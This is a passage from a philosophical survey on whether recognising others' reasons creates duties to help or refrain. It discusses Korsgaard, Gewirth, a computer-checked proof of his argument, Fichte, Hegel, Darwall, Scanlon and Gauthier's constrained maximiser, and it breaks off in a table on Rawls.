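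Ayars offers an explanation of why other people's reasons should call for restraint. As a non-cognitivist, she takes judgements about what people should do to be practical attitudes rather than descriptions of facts. On Allan Gibbard's version of this view, someone who thinks that Aisha should climb a mountain is planning to climb it if she is ever in Aisha's exact situation. Ayars objects that two people could then make opposite judgements about Aisha without disagreeing, because each would be planning only for herself. She proposes that to judge that Aisha should climb is to decide, on Aisha's behalf, that she is to climb. On her view, someone who judges that Aisha has a reason to climb must also count that reason against any decision to interfere.

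This would take a person directly from the second step to a modest version of the third, on which she has a reason not to interfere. But it depends on a disputed theory of what such judgements are. The chess player who thinks her opponent should attack does not seem to have decided anything on his behalf. And Ayars concedes that an egoist who denies that other people's reasons have any claim on him does not seem confused about what reasons are.

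*Social Relations and Constructivist Publicity of Reasons* explains the same restraint by what people intend. Most of us intend that we all respect one another's important projects, and each of us intends this partly because the others do. Dave shares this intention, but Bill, who interferes with other people whenever he likes, does not. People seem to have much less reason to keep out of Bill's way than out of Dave's, which would be puzzling if everybody's reasons were public by nature. A Kantian can agree that others may restrain Bill when he interferes with them, but will insist that Bill is as much a person as Dave. If Bill were drowning, his past interference would not make his need for help less urgent.

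### From valuing one's own goals to valuing everyone

Korsgaard also has an older argument for valuing humanity, which she found in Kant and which does not depend on language. Markovits and Walden (2018), in *Kantian Constructivism*, set out an argument of this kind in six steps:

1. I value the ends that I rationally set myself, and I take myself to have reason to pursue them.
2. Their value is conditional, because I would have no reason to pursue them if I had not set them.
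3. So I must see myself as giving my ends their value.
4. So I must see myself as having unconditional value, because of my capacity to set ends.
5. I must grant the same unconditional value to every other rational being.
6. So I must treat humanity, in myself and in others, always as an end and never merely as a means.

The philosopher Rae Langton was tempted to call this "a chain of non sequiturs". A gardener may value her roses for themselves, without supposing that they would be worthless if she had never taken up gardening. Even if her choice did make them valuable, it would not follow that she was valuable herself. *A Reconstruction of Korsgaard on Autonomy's Objective Value* (Erkan, 2025) quotes Langton's remark that we have no more reason to expect the creators of goodness to be good than to expect people who paint things blue to be blue.

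Andrea Sangiovanni argues that Korsgaard confuses an account of what people do when they value something with an account of what makes it good. Even if valuing a friendship consists in reflecting on it and endorsing it, the friendship may still be good because the friend is kind. This account of valuing also doesn't show that the capacity to endorse things is good in itself.

Paul Guyer's doubts, which Erkan also describes, bear more directly on obligations to other people. A power to create values does not limit which values a person creates, so it does not explain why anyone should avoid creating values that conflict with other people's, or should respect their ends at all. Defining a rational agent as someone who respects others would assume what the argument was supposed to prove. Guyer also thinks that if people must value humanity in order to be agents, someone can ask why they should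 care about being agents. On his reading, Kant starts from the value of freedom, which needs no further justification. That answers the question about agency, but an egoist who values only his own freedom would not accept Kant's starting point.

Korsgaard (2021), in *Valuing Our Humanity*, answers the objection about blue paint and manure by considering what it normally means to value a person. She no longer relies on the general claim that whatever gives other things their value must be valuable itself. She says that we value people by treating what they choose and take an interest in as mattering. A man who works for years on an organ because it is important to him treats his own interests this way, so he values himself, whether or not he has ever thought about it.

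This is a good answer to Langton on the restorer's attitude to himself. It also explains why helping someone with her goals is a way of valuing her. But it does not show that he has to value anyone else. In more recent work, Korsgaard compares humanity with citizenship. If I say that I may vote because I am a citizen, I cannot deny that you may vote if you are a citizen too. The comparison works if the restorer claims that his goals matter because he is a human being who has chosen them, but Sidgwick's careful egoist makes no such claim. In the 1996 book version of *The Sources of Normativity*, Korsgaard herself wrote that consistency could make a person admit that other people's goals give those people reasons, without making her share those reasons.

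Markovits and Walden try to supply what is missing, beginning with a man who says he flosses for its own sake and gives the same answer about everything else he does. His values seem arbitrary because nothing connects them. Most people floss to protect their teeth, protect their teeth to avoid pain, and so on, and Markovits and Walden think people are under rational pressure to trace such chains back to a single source. Parfit objected that unity is no merit in itself, since somebody who cared only about his stamp collection would have very unified desires. They reply that a collector who made stamps the source of all value would be dismissing nearly everyone else's values from the start, and would have nothing left to value if he lost interest in stamps. Happiness is a better candidate, but people value many things whether or not these make them happy. If the source is the human capacity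 to value things, we can give everyone's ends the benefit of the doubt until we find that they conflict with respect for persons.

This attitude to strangers and their hobbies is attractive, but it presupposes that a rational person wants her values to make sense from other people's points of view. Markovits and Walden raise this difficulty themselves. They imagine a woman called Clarissa, who accepts that her own capacity for valuing is the source of all her values and asks why she should not stop there.

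Erkan replies to Langton, Guyer and Sangiovanni by reconstructing Korsgaard's theory. Langton had asked how people could have a value that doesn't depend on anything else if they get it from being valued. She suggested that a value can be both conferred and intrinsic when the relation that confers it lies within the thing itself, as it does when a person values herself. Erkan builds a social account on this suggestion. When somebody acts for a reason, she commits herself to treating it as a reason in similar circumstances. These commitments gradually shape her identity and show that she regards herself as having the authority to decide how to live. She has this authority because of abilities that other people have too. Values become objective as people recognise one another's reasons in a life they share. Erkan thinks the value of rational reflection ends Guyer's series of further questions.

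The reconstruction is a better answer to Langton than to Guyer. Erkan says that endorsing one's own reasons is "consistent with" recognising the same authority in everyone else, but a Kantian needs to show that it would be inconsistent not to. Erkan is also mainly concerned with paternalism, or overriding people's decisions for their own good. If the argument succeeds, it explains why nobody should take over the restorer's search. But the woman opposite could fully respect his right to look wherever he liked without ever mentioning the archive.

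Erkan also describes a woman whose depression is so severe that she values nothing, including herself. As Erkan understands Korsgaard's theory, nothing is then valuable for her. People who wanted to help her by sharing her ends would find none to share, though she may need help far more than the climber or the restorer does. Herman's reading of Kant handles this case better, because the woman still needs food, safety and treatment to recover the ability to choose, and other people can have a duty to help her get them before she wants anything.

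## Arguments from agency and standing to rights and claims

Alan Gewirth also started from what people need in order to act, but he did not require them to value humanity first. In *Reason and Morality* (1978), he argued that anyone who acts for a purpose, even a burglar, must claim certain rights for himself and then grant them to everyone else who can act. If Gewirth was right, recognising another agent obliges us to respect her rights, but not to advance whatever goals she has.

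### Gewirth's argument

Gewirth did not try to derive rights from facts about human beings. He followed an agent's own reasoning and asked what she has to accept if she is not to contradict the fact that she is acting for a purpose. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* sets out the argument roughly as follows:

1. I act voluntarily for some purpose, and I count that purpose as good, at least in the sense that I think it worth achieving.
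2. Whatever my purpose is, I need freedom and well-being to achieve it.
3. So I must regard my freedom and well-being as necessary goods.
4. So I must hold that other people should not interfere with them, which amounts to claiming a right to them.
5. I make this claim simply because I am an agent with purposes.
6. So I must accept that all agents have a right to freedom and well-being.

Gewirth used "freedom" to mean control over one's behaviour through informed and unforced choice, so both deception and violence can take it away. Well-being has three levels. The first includes life, health, food and shelter. The second includes what keeps a person's ability to act from shrinking, such as not being robbed or slandered, and the third includes what increases that ability, such as education and income. Gewirth's conclusion, the Principle of Generic Consistency, requires each agent to respect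 the rights to freedom and well-being of the people her actions affect, as well as her own.

The rights include a right to be helped. People must help others to have freedom and well-being when those others cannot do so by their own efforts and when they can help without giving up anything comparable. Someone who can save a drowning child only by ruining her own clothes has to do it, because a person needs life more than clothes in order to act.

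The man restoring the church organ has a weaker case. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gewirth's right to help covers what people need for successful action in general, not what they need because of their personal interests. The restorer can live and act well without knowing who built his organ, so the woman opposite violates no right by saying nothing, though she would violate one by deliberately sending him to the wrong archive. However, Deryck Beyleveld (2013), in *Williams’ False Dilemma*, counts accurate information about one's purposes among the general conditions of successful action. If that included the whereabouts of an organ-builder's records, the right to well-being would cover almost anything that helps someone achieve a goal.

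### From needing something to having a right to it

Bernard Williams examined an argument like Gewirth's in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). He accepted the final step, because if being an agent is enough to give me a right, it is enough to give you one. He thought the mistake came earlier, when the agent first claims a right.

Beyleveld explains the objection with two agents called Albert and Brenda. Each needs their own freedom, so each has a reason to want the other not to interfere with it. But these reasons come from each agent's own purposes, and neither has been shown a reason not to interfere with the other. Two people in the sea with one lifejacket are in the same position. Each can see that the other needs it just as much, but can reach for it without self-contradiction.

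Williams also objected that if wanting something badly enough gave Albert a right to it, he would have a right to the success of all his projects. Williams further argued that Albert need not lay down any rule about interference. Albert can refuse to grant Brenda a right to interfere with him without claiming that she has a duty not to.

Beyleveld, Gewirth's most persistent defender, thinks these objections succeed against the argument Williams discussed but not against Gewirth's own. Gewirth's argument rests on a principle of instrumental reason rather than on what Albert wants. The principle is that someone who needs a thing for his purpose ought to get it or give up the purpose, and anyone who rejects this does not understand what it is to do something for a purpose. Since freedom and well-being are necessary for every purpose, Albert ought to defend them for as long as he means to go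 on acting. But he is free to drop his particular projects, so he doesn't have to claim a right to their success.

Albert still has to get from "I ought to defend my freedom" to "Brenda ought not to interfere with it". Gewirth held that anyone who thinks he ought to do something must think, by the same standard, that he ought to have the means to do it. Albert cannot defend his freedom if Brenda takes it away, so by the standard of his own purposes she ought not to take it. Beyleveld concedes that this "ought" serves Albert's purposes and not Brenda's. Gewirth called the right Albert claims at this stage prudential, because it protects only Albert's interests. He thought it became moral once Albert extended it to all agents.

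Albert might avoid extending the right to others by saying that he has it because he is clever. He would then have to accept that he would lose it if he became stupid. But he would still be an agent and would still have to claim the right, so it cannot depend on his cleverness. This reply is sound if Albert has claimed a right in the ordinary sense, one that other people have reason to respect. If he means only that Brenda's interference would defeat his purposes, then consistency makes him admit only that his interference would defeat hers, which he can readily do. Gewirth needs the weaker meaning to show that Albert must claim the right, but he cannot derive a duty to others from that claim without the stronger one.

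Williams says that Albert can decline to make any rule. Beyleveld replies that Albert could take only four positions. He could think that interference with his freedom is required, that others have a right to interfere, that interference is forbidden, or that it is neither forbidden nor anybody's right. Beyleveld thinks Albert can consistently hold only that interference is forbidden, because he ought to oppose it.

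The chess player seems to be a counterexample. While she is playing to win, she ought to oppose an attack on her king, but she doesn't think her opponent is forbidden to attack. Beyleveld could answer that she can give up chess, whereas nobody can stop being an agent and still make decisions. That shows Albert cannot escape his reason to resist Brenda, but not that his reason is also a reason for her.

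Beyleveld has since added an argument from mutual recognition. According to this argument, Albert ought to defend his freedom unless he is willing to lose it, so his will has final authority over whether he ought to defend it, simply because he is an agent. Brenda's will has the same authority over her freedom because she is an agent too. If Albert overrode her, he would be treating his will as the authority over her person after admitting that hers is. But a requirement can depend entirely on one person's will without giving others a duty to defer to her. Whether Brenda ought to save for a holiday in Greece depends on whether she wants to go, and that alone gives nobody a reason to leave her savings untouched.

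Beyleveld (2011), in *The principle of generic consistency as the supreme principle of human rights*, acknowledges "widespread scepticism" about Gewirth's claim. He also offers a more modest argument for people who already accept that they should treat any agent's unavoidable commitments as their own. They must give Brenda's need for freedom the same importance as Albert's, and the rights follow easily. The egoist has not accepted that premise, but most people have accepted something like it.

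Even if the full argument succeeds, Albert need not treat all of Brenda's purposes as reasons for him to act, as Beyleveld explicitly says. He has to respect only what she must claim as an agent, and otherwise both may live as they like.

### Whether rights need a society

Alasdair MacIntyre, in *After Virtue* (1981), agrees with Williams that needing something differs from having a right to it, and he adds a historical objection. People can claim a right only where socially established rules determine who is entitled to what. Otherwise, claiming one would be like presenting a cheque in a society that had no money. An extract from the book, Church Life Journal's *The Fractured Metaphysics of Protests*, adds that no ancient or medieval language had an expression for "a right" until about 1400. MacIntyre admits that this doesn't prove human rights didn't exist before then, only that nobody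 could have known about them. He rejects them, saying that belief in them is "one with belief in witches and in unicorns", because he thinks every attempt to justify them has failed.

In *A Brief Rejoinder*, Gewirth (1985) replied that the rights he attributes to agents rest on the needs of action, and that people in every society, not just modern individualists, want to achieve their purposes. This is a fair answer to the point about history. A medieval serf who told a thief to let go of his pig made a demand anybody could understand, whatever words his language had for it. But the thief could understand the demand and still ask why he should comply, which was Williams's question.

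### What the computer-checked proof assumes

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, wrote Gewirth's argument in a formal language and checked it with Isabelle, a program that verifies proofs. They proved that, from the standpoint of every agent, every agent has a right to freedom and well-being. The proof is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject an axiom or a definition.

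Gewirth had not stated all of the axioms. The full version, the Archive of Formal Proofs' *Theory GewirthArgument*, contains comments on what Fuenmayor and Benzmüller had to add:

- Being an agent is essential to whoever is one. It follows that anyone who is an agent from her own point of view is an agent from everyone else's.
- If something is possible, and an agent must by definition count it as good, then it ought to be so.
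- If something ought to be so, then it ought to be possible. (The usual principle is that "ought" implies "can". They call their version "ought implies *ought to* can".)
- Somebody interferes with a state of affairs exactly when it is not possible for that state of affairs to come about.

Given these, the proof is short. My freedom and well-being are necessary goods for me, so I ought to have them. It therefore ought to be possible for me to have them, which means nobody ought to interfere with them. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller define a right as an obligation on everyone not to interfere, so I have a right to freedom and well-being.

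The axiom about goodness takes the step that Williams disputed. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller describe its obligation as instrumental, meaning that it serves the agent's purposes, but their formal "ought" doesn't record whose purposes it serves. What is necessarily good for Albert ought to be so without qualification, so Brenda, among others, ought not to prevent it. An egoist would accept only that it ought to be so for the sake of Albert's purposes. The axiom was the weakest they could find that made the proof work, which suggests that the gap Williams noticed is hard to close with weaker assumptions, though it doesn't rule out a better proof.

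The axiom about interference has the odd consequence that, if a landslide makes it impossible for me to be well, some person has interfered with my well-being.

The proof also shows that recognition contributes little to the obligation. The program derives each agent's ability to recognise the others from the axiom that agency is essential. But by recognising Brenda, Albert learns only that she is an agent. Without the axiom about goodness, he could know this and still have no obligation to her.

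### Recognition as a status that people grant

Gewirth treats recognising another agent as acknowledging a fact about her, whereas the tradition from Johann Gottlieb Fichte to G. W. F. Hegel treats it as granting her a status. Iser (2026) writes in *Recognition* that recognising someone as an autonomous agent means valuing her for being one, and that it often brings obligations to show this in how one treats her. In *Toward a Post-Kantian Constructivism*, Samuel (2023) compares recognising someone with recognising an object as holy. Someone who recognises an object as holy handles it carefully and is upset when others drop it, even if he has never put into words the thought that it is holy.

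Fichte argued in *Foundations of Natural Right* (1796) that nobody can think of herself as acting freely in the world without thinking of others as free too. He thought a person could first become aware of her own freedom only if somebody else called on her to act. A father who says "Come and help me" to his small daughter gives her a reason to act but leaves her able to refuse, and she discovers that she can decide. Fichte called this a summons, and thought that bringing up children largely consists of it.

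To summon someone is to treat them as free, and Fichte thought people could go on recognising one another only by acting accordingly. As *Between Thinking and Acting* quotes him, I must limit my own freedom to leave room for the other person's. But he kept this principle of right separate from morality. He thought it bound people who wanted to live among other free beings, and anyone who did not could only be told to leave human society. Clarke (2009) argues in *Fichte and Hegel on Recognition* that Hegel's main change was to make recognition a moral attitude even within the sphere of rights.

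Hegel also argued that recognition has to be mutual to be worth having. In the *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807), a master forces a bondsman to acknowledge him but gains little from it because he does not value the bondsman's opinion. Samuel adds that two people who happen to recognise each other may still lack mutual recognition. He imagines seeing a friend across a park as she looks into a restaurant window. She sees his reflection in the glass, but neither knows that the other has noticed. If she turned round and waved, they would be jointly aware of each other.

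If this tradition is right, an egoist who thinks himself completely self-sufficient has misunderstood how he became an agent. It is harder to say what he owes anyone. A man may have learned to speak only because his parents spoke to him, but it doesn't follow that he must talk to strangers. Samuel sympathises with attempts to derive morality from mutual recognition but doubts that any account of agency is enough to settle particular duties. He finds it more promising to study, as Hegel did, how people recognise one another within actual forms of social life.

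On Fichte's view, the woman on the train gives the restorer all he is due by leaving him free to look for his records. A Hegelian would say this depends on how passengers on that train usually treat one another. Her silence might be a snub where passengers commonly join in one another's conversations, but it would probably mean nothing in a quiet carriage full of commuters.

### Demands and the authority to make them

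Some duties merely concern a person, while others are owed to her. Samuel gives the example of someone who promises himself to smile at strangers more often. If he breaks the promise out of grumpiness, he has let himself down, but he hasn't wronged the stranger who walked past. By contrast, an applicant who hides her rival's interview letter wrongs the rival, who can complain on her own behalf.

The American philosopher Stephen Darwall built his account of morality around such complaints. In *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006), he considers a man standing on a woman's foot. She might get him to feel sorry for her, so that he sees her pain as a bad thing he is well placed to end. He would then have much the same reason to move anybody's foot out of harm's way. She might instead demand that he get off, which would give him a different kind of reason, one that depends on her authority to make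 the demand and on his being answerable to her.

Darwall's argument from such demands runs roughly as follows:

1. When I make a demand of you, as opposed to forcing you, I expect you to comply because the demand is legitimate.
2. So I suppose that you can see that it is legitimate, and can hold yourself to it and blame yourself if you ignore it.
3. To do that, you must be able to make the same demand of yourself, as one person with the authority to make demands.
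4. So in addressing you I presuppose that you and I share a basic authority to make demands of each other as free and rational persons.

Darwall concludes that anyone who makes demands of other people has already committed herself to "the equal dignity of free and rational persons" (quoted in Samuel).

The third and fourth steps are the doubtful ones. A sergeant who orders a private to clean his boots assumes that the private can understand the order and reproach himself for disobeying it, but not that the private may give him orders. Darwall accepts this but thinks the sergeant's rank rests on a more basic authority that both men have, which entitles the private to object to being treated in ways nobody could justify to him. That describes modern armies well enough, but a feudal lord might expect his peasants to hold themselves to his commands without thinking that they could demand anything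 of him. He would be mistaken about their dignity, but he would not obviously be contradicting himself.

Darwall's argument also does not apply to people who make no demands, such as a gunman who takes a wallet by threat without claiming a right to it, or a consistent egoist who has given up resentment. It still applies to nearly everyone else, but because they themselves make demands of others, not because they understand others' goals.

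The restorer has made no demand on the woman opposite. Suppose he asks her whether she knows anything about organ-builders. He has addressed her as someone who can answer, and if she ignores him, she slights him. He can probably also demand that she not lie. Whether he can demand to be told about the archive depends on what people may reasonably require of one another, and Darwall turned to contractualism for help with that question.

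### Principles that nobody could reasonably reject

T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) is the best-known contractualist account of such requirements. Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. Scanlon's people know who they are when they choose principles, unlike the parties in John Rawls's theory of justice. To test a principle, one considers how it would affect people in each position it creates, such as needing help or being able to give it, and compares the strongest objection anyone would have to it with the strongest objection to the alternatives. A person can object only on her own behalf, so many tiny complaints do not add up to a large one.

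In this way, Scanlon derives two duties to help. Under his principle of rescue, it is wrong not to prevent something very bad from happening to someone, or not to relieve a dire plight, when doing so takes only a slight or moderate sacrifice. His principle of helpfulness applies when nothing terrible is at stake. Scanlon imagines learning, in conversation with someone, that he has information that would save her a great deal of time and effort in pursuing her projects. He thinks it would be wrong to keep it from her merely out of indifference.

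This is almost exactly the restorer's case. If everyone were free to withhold such information, he might spend months writing to the wrong archives, whereas a requirement to share it would take a minute of the woman's time. Her objection to the requirement is so much weaker than his objection to letting people withhold the information that she could not reasonably reject the requirement. On Scanlon's view, she therefore has an obligation to help, which is the fourth step, even though the restorer is not in need and has not asked. Unlike Scanlon's speaker, she has only overheard the conversation, so a very shy person might have some excuse for not joining in, but someone who couldn't be bothered would not.

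The woman has to recognise the restorer's reasons to tell how strong his objection to her silence would be, because that depends on what he is trying to do and how much the archive would help him. But his wanting the records doesn't make finding them her goal too. She owes him the information because she could not justify her silence to him.

The same comparison explains why the other two cases have different answers. A job applicant could reasonably reject a principle that made her give up her own chance of a salary whenever a rival needed it, but the rival could reasonably reject a principle that let her hide his letter. The cheated man's former partner could reject any principle that allowed people to give his address to an arsonist, even though the partner behaved badly.

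Small acts of help can add up to a large burden if enough people need them. An archivist who overheard a hundred conversations a day, and helped each time, might have little time left for her own work. Scanlon says that under the principle of rescue, a person's earlier sacrifices count towards the limit on what others can ask of her, and a similar limit seems reasonable for helpfulness. Elizabeth Ashford argued in 2003 that his contractualism is still very demanding in a world with so many people in desperate need, since each of them has a stronger objection than the comfortable people who could help.

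Other critics think the test is circular. It seems reasonable to reject a permission to stay silent because we already believe that people should not let others lose months to save themselves a minute. If so, the appeal to rejection adds nothing. Scanlon can reply that the test excludes some considerations, such as the sum of many small benefits to different people, and so does not merely repeat what we already believed. But it leaves much to judgement. Someone who thought strangers should mind their own business might give more weight to being left alone than Scanlon does, and the test includes no method of weighing reasons that could show she is wrong.

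Scanlon also has to explain why anyone should care about justifying herself to others. He thinks living with people on terms they could not reasonably reject is valuable in itself, and he calls this a relation of mutual recognition. He would say that Serena, who walked past the injured hiker, has reason to want such a relation whatever she already cares about. Williams denied that there are reasons of this kind.

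## Reciprocity and mutual advantage as the source of duties to help

Some philosophers have tried to explain duties to others by what people gain from one another, a kind of reason that even Williams could accept. On this view, a duty to help comes from an exchange that has already begun or that both sides can expect to gain from. Seeing why a stranger wants something creates no such duty. Recognising other people still matters, because it lets a person work out whom she can deal with.

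Hume described the difficulty in a passage of the *Treatise* about two farmers, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. One farmer's corn is ripe today and his neighbour's will be ripe tomorrow. Both would gain by working together on both days, but neither has any kindness for the other. Because they understand each other's motives, the neighbour expects that if he helps today he will get nothing back tomorrow. Neither helps, and both lose their harvests "for want of mutual confidence and security". This is a prisoner's dilemma in which the players move in turn.

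Neighbours who farm side by side for years have a self-interested reason to help each other, because a farmer who refuses this summer risks being left alone next summer. Hume thought that people learn from this to do a service to another "without bearing him any real kindness". But a farmer who is about to sell up has nothing more to gain from helping. If both neighbours know which harvest will be their last, neither has a self-interested reason to help with it. Neither then has one the summer before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier harvest. In practice, people play long games of known length much as they play games with no fixed end, except in the last few rounds.

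### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

The philosopher David Gauthier wanted to show that it can be rational to help even with the last harvest. Thomas Hobbes had considered a similar problem in *Leviathan* (1651), where a character called the Fool thinks it reasonable to break agreements whenever doing so benefits him. Hobbes answered that no society would admit such a man except "by the error of them that receive him". In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier developed this answer into a theory of morality for people who may care nothing for one another.

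Gauthier thought that morality is needed only where everyone would end up worse off if each pursued his own gain. Sugden, in *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, recounts an example of Gauthier's in which no moral constraint is needed. In 1910, a traveller from Leicester has arranged for a friend to meet her train in London at five past twelve. When it is too late to communicate, they realise that two trains arrive at that time, at different stations. Both know that one railway carries more passengers, so they can both choose its station. This requires coherence rather than cooperation, because neither gives anything up by choosing that station.

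Gauthier addressed problems like the farmers' by describing what he called a constrained maximiser. A straightforward maximiser does whatever is best for himself, given what he expects others to do. A constrained maximiser does her part in a joint plan that would benefit everyone on fair terms, provided that she expects the others to do theirs. The plan may be one they actually agreed on, or one they would have agreed on if they had been able to bargain. When she expects the others to cheat, she acts as a straightforward maximiser would.

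A fair division depends on what each person could have claimed. Suppose two shepherds can gain ninety sheep by working together and none by working alone. One has room for all ninety, but the other for only forty-five. If each sheep they can keep is worth the same to them, Gauthier's rule gives them sixty and thirty. Each gives up a third of the most he could have claimed, and any other division would make one of them give up a larger share.

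Gauthier's agent has to recognise a disposition, which is different from understanding why someone has a goal. She can deal with a collector whose hobby baffles her if he keeps his word, but must avoid a swindler even though she easily understands his wish for money. The two kinds of recognition are connected, though. Morton (2001) argues in *Psychology for Cooperators* that because humans lack a fixed repertoire of social acts, they have to attribute beliefs, desires and character to one another in order to cooperate.

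### When the disposition pays

Suppose people meet in pairs and play the prisoner's dilemma once, with the payoffs used earlier: 5 for exploiting a cooperator, 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 0 for being exploited. A share *r* of the population are constrained maximisers, and the rest are straightforward maximisers. Let *p* be the chance that two constrained maximisers who meet recognise each other and cooperate. Let *q* be the chance that a constrained maximiser who meets a straightforward maximiser mistakes him for a constrained one, while he recognises her and exploits her. In all other meetings, both players defect.

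A constrained maximiser can expect the following:

- With chance *r* she meets someone like herself. She gets 3 with chance *p* and 1 otherwise, which averages 1 + 2*p*.
- With chance 1 − *r* she meets an exploiter. She gets 0 with chance *q* and 1 otherwise, which averages 1 − *q*.
- Her overall average is *r*(1 + 2*p*) + (1 − *r*)(1 − *q*), or 1 + 2*rp* − (1 − *r*)*q*.

When a straightforward maximiser meets a constrained maximiser, he gets 5 with chance *q* and 1 otherwise. He always gets 1 when he meets another straightforward maximiser. If *r* is his chance of meeting a constrained maximiser, his average is 1 + 4*rq*.

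The constrained maximiser does better when 2*rp* − (1 − *r*)*q* is greater than 4*rq*. Moving the terms in *q* to one side and dividing by 2*rq* gives the condition

*p*/*q* > 2 + (1 − *r*)/(2*r*).

The 2 comes from comparing an exploiter's gain from a successful deception (5 instead of 1) with cooperators' gain from each other (3 instead of 1). The other term reflects the loss from being fooled, which matters more when there are few cooperators.

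| Share of constrained maximisers (*r*) | *p*/*q* must exceed |
|---|---|
| 90% | about 2.06 |
| 50% | 2.5 |
| 10% | 6.5 |
| 1% | 51.5 |

If half the population are constrained maximisers, with *p* at 0.8 and *q* at 0.2, the constrained maximisers average 1.7 and the exploiters 1.4. If *q* rises to 0.4 and nothing else changes, the constrained maximisers average 1.6 and the exploiters 1.8. People's goals and the benefits of cooperation are the same as before, but constrained maximisation is no longer the more advantageous disposition because people misjudge one another more often.

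Gauthier's argument depends on *q*, Hobbes's "error of them that receive him", being small. If nobody ever mistook an exploiter for a cooperator, constrained maximisers would do better than exploiters whenever any of them managed to cooperate. If people couldn't tell the two apart and trusted everyone equally, *p* would equal *q*, and constrained maximisation would never be advantageous, even if almost everyone were a cooperator. Gauthier assumed that people are "translucent", meaning that others can read their dispositions better than chance but not with certainty. Sugden points out that this doesn't prove constrained maximisation is always better. How translucent people are is an empirical question, and Epley's couples, who predicted each other's attitudes only moderately well, give little reason for confidence that people are translucent enough.

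Exploiters also have a strong incentive to look trustworthy. *Rationality, Transparency, and Evolutionary Selection* argues that physical features that signal how someone will behave could not evolve in a way that would support Gauthier's conclusion, and that completely transparent decision procedures are logically impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows the kind of problem that can arise when one player intends to copy the other and the other intends to do the opposite, since they cannot both succeed. Partial transparency avoids this inconsistency and can still produce conditional cooperation.

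Recognising an exploiter is useful only if one can treat him differently. A farmer can refuse to help a neighbour who has cheated others. But a lighthouse guides every ship, including those whose owners never paid for it, and a taxpayer cannot restrict the benefits of his taxes to honest citizens.

### From a useful disposition to an obligation

Even with good recognition, it may not be rational to keep a bargain when the time comes. The farmer whose corn is already in has had the benefit, and can now only lose by helping his neighbour. Parfit showed that it can be rational to acquire a disposition to act irrationally. In his example, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens the safe, so the man takes a drug that makes him too irrational for threats to work. Taking the drug is rational, but this doesn't make what he does under its influence rational. Gauthier held that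 if a disposition serves a person best, the choices that express it are rational too. Parfit's example makes this hard to accept as a general principle, though keeping one's word is much less strange than what the drugged man does.

Gauthier also treated other people's dispositions as fixed when he asked which disposition a person should choose. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, argues that this reasoning works for one person entering a population of simple rule-followers, but that two rational people who are both choosing will both become constrained maximisers only under very demanding assumptions.

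Kuhn (2016), in *Gauthier and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, notes that the prisoner's dilemma has a central but shifting role in Gauthier's work, and that authorities on game theory have disputed its use in moral theory. If the payoffs already describe what a player will choose in the game, rational cooperation is a contradiction. Sugden avoids this by letting the payoffs represent what a person would choose if the outcome depended on her alone. This leaves open how she should act when the outcome also depends on someone else, so Gauthier can argue that cooperation can be rational without contradicting himself.

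An objection that seems to me morally more serious concerns people who cooperate whatever others do. The philosopher Peter Danielson wrote computer programs that played the prisoner's dilemma and could read one another's code. One of them cooperates only with players who would respond to defection by defecting. It does as well as Gauthier's constrained maximiser against most opponents, and better against unconditional cooperators, because it defects against them and gets 5, while the constrained maximiser cooperates and gets 3. If advantage is what justifies cooperating, then recognising that someone will help unconditionally appears to be a reason to exploit her.

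The two job applicants can still reach a useful bargain without speaking. If each hid the other's letter and lied about her, both might lose the job to someone else, so both gain from a fair contest. Gauthier can therefore explain why each should leave the other's letter alone, and why neither has to give up her own chance of the salary. But the bargain would no longer bind an applicant who knows that her rival cheats, and most people would still think it wrong for her to hide the rival's letter.

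In the train example, any duty to help depends on whether strangers have a practice of passing on useful information. Nearly everyone would gain from such a practice, since giving this help takes a minute and receiving it may save months. A constrained maximiser would join in if she expected enough others to do the same. Otherwise, the organ restorer's search would give her no reason to speak.

### Returning what one has received

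People often feel obliged to return a favour even when they will never see the giver again. In "The Norm of Reciprocity" (1960), the American sociologist Alvin Gouldner proposed that nearly all societies share a norm requiring, at minimum, that people help those who have helped them and do not injure them. He distinguished this norm from mere exchange. Two traders may exchange goods only because each wants what the other has, whereas someone who accepts the norm thinks she owes a return.

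Gouldner thought the norm of reciprocity also helps exchanges to begin. Hume's farmer hesitates to help his neighbour because the neighbour will have no reason to repay him. If both believe that people must repay help, the farmer can risk going first. The norm makes cooperation possible between people who don't trust each other's kindness, but its usefulness doesn't show that they are right to accept it. A norm may be nearly universal because it is useful, and Gouldner knew that many societies also have norms of returning injuries.

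The American philosopher Lawrence Becker gave the moral defence in *Reciprocity* (1986), treating reciprocity as a virtue, a settled disposition that people have good reason to develop. Someone who has it returns good for good in proportion to what she receives, makes reparation for harm she does, and resists evil without doing evil in return. She regards all this as obligatory. Unlike Gauthier's agent, she doesn't ask whether a particular return is part of a profitable bargain, and she may owe something for benefits she never asked for.

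Suppose the restorer had lifted the woman's heavy suitcase onto the rack when she boarded. Her silence about the archive would then seem worse. She understands his search no better than before, so the difference must come from his help with the suitcase. She can tell from what she understands about his search what would be a fitting return. On Becker's account, she would owe him a fitting return even if she were getting off at the next station.

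Even if the wronged man had once lent the listener money when she was desperate, she wouldn't owe him his partner's address. A debt of gratitude doesn't entitle him to any repayment he chooses. Becker's virtue of reciprocity requires her to return good, and helping with arson would do evil to someone else.

### Rawls between altruism and advantage

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls placed reciprocity between impartiality, which he described as altruistic because it is moved by the general good, and mutual advantage, on which everyone must gain relative to their present or expected situation. For Rawls, a society's terms are reciprocal when everyone benefits compared with a benchmark of equality. An invented example with a landowner and a worker shows how the three ideas can disagree:

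| Arrangement | Landowner | Worker | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present situation | 25 | 2 | 27 |
| Equal shares | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| A | 15 | 12 | 27 |
| B | 30 | 9 | 39 |
| C | 8 | 40 | 48 |

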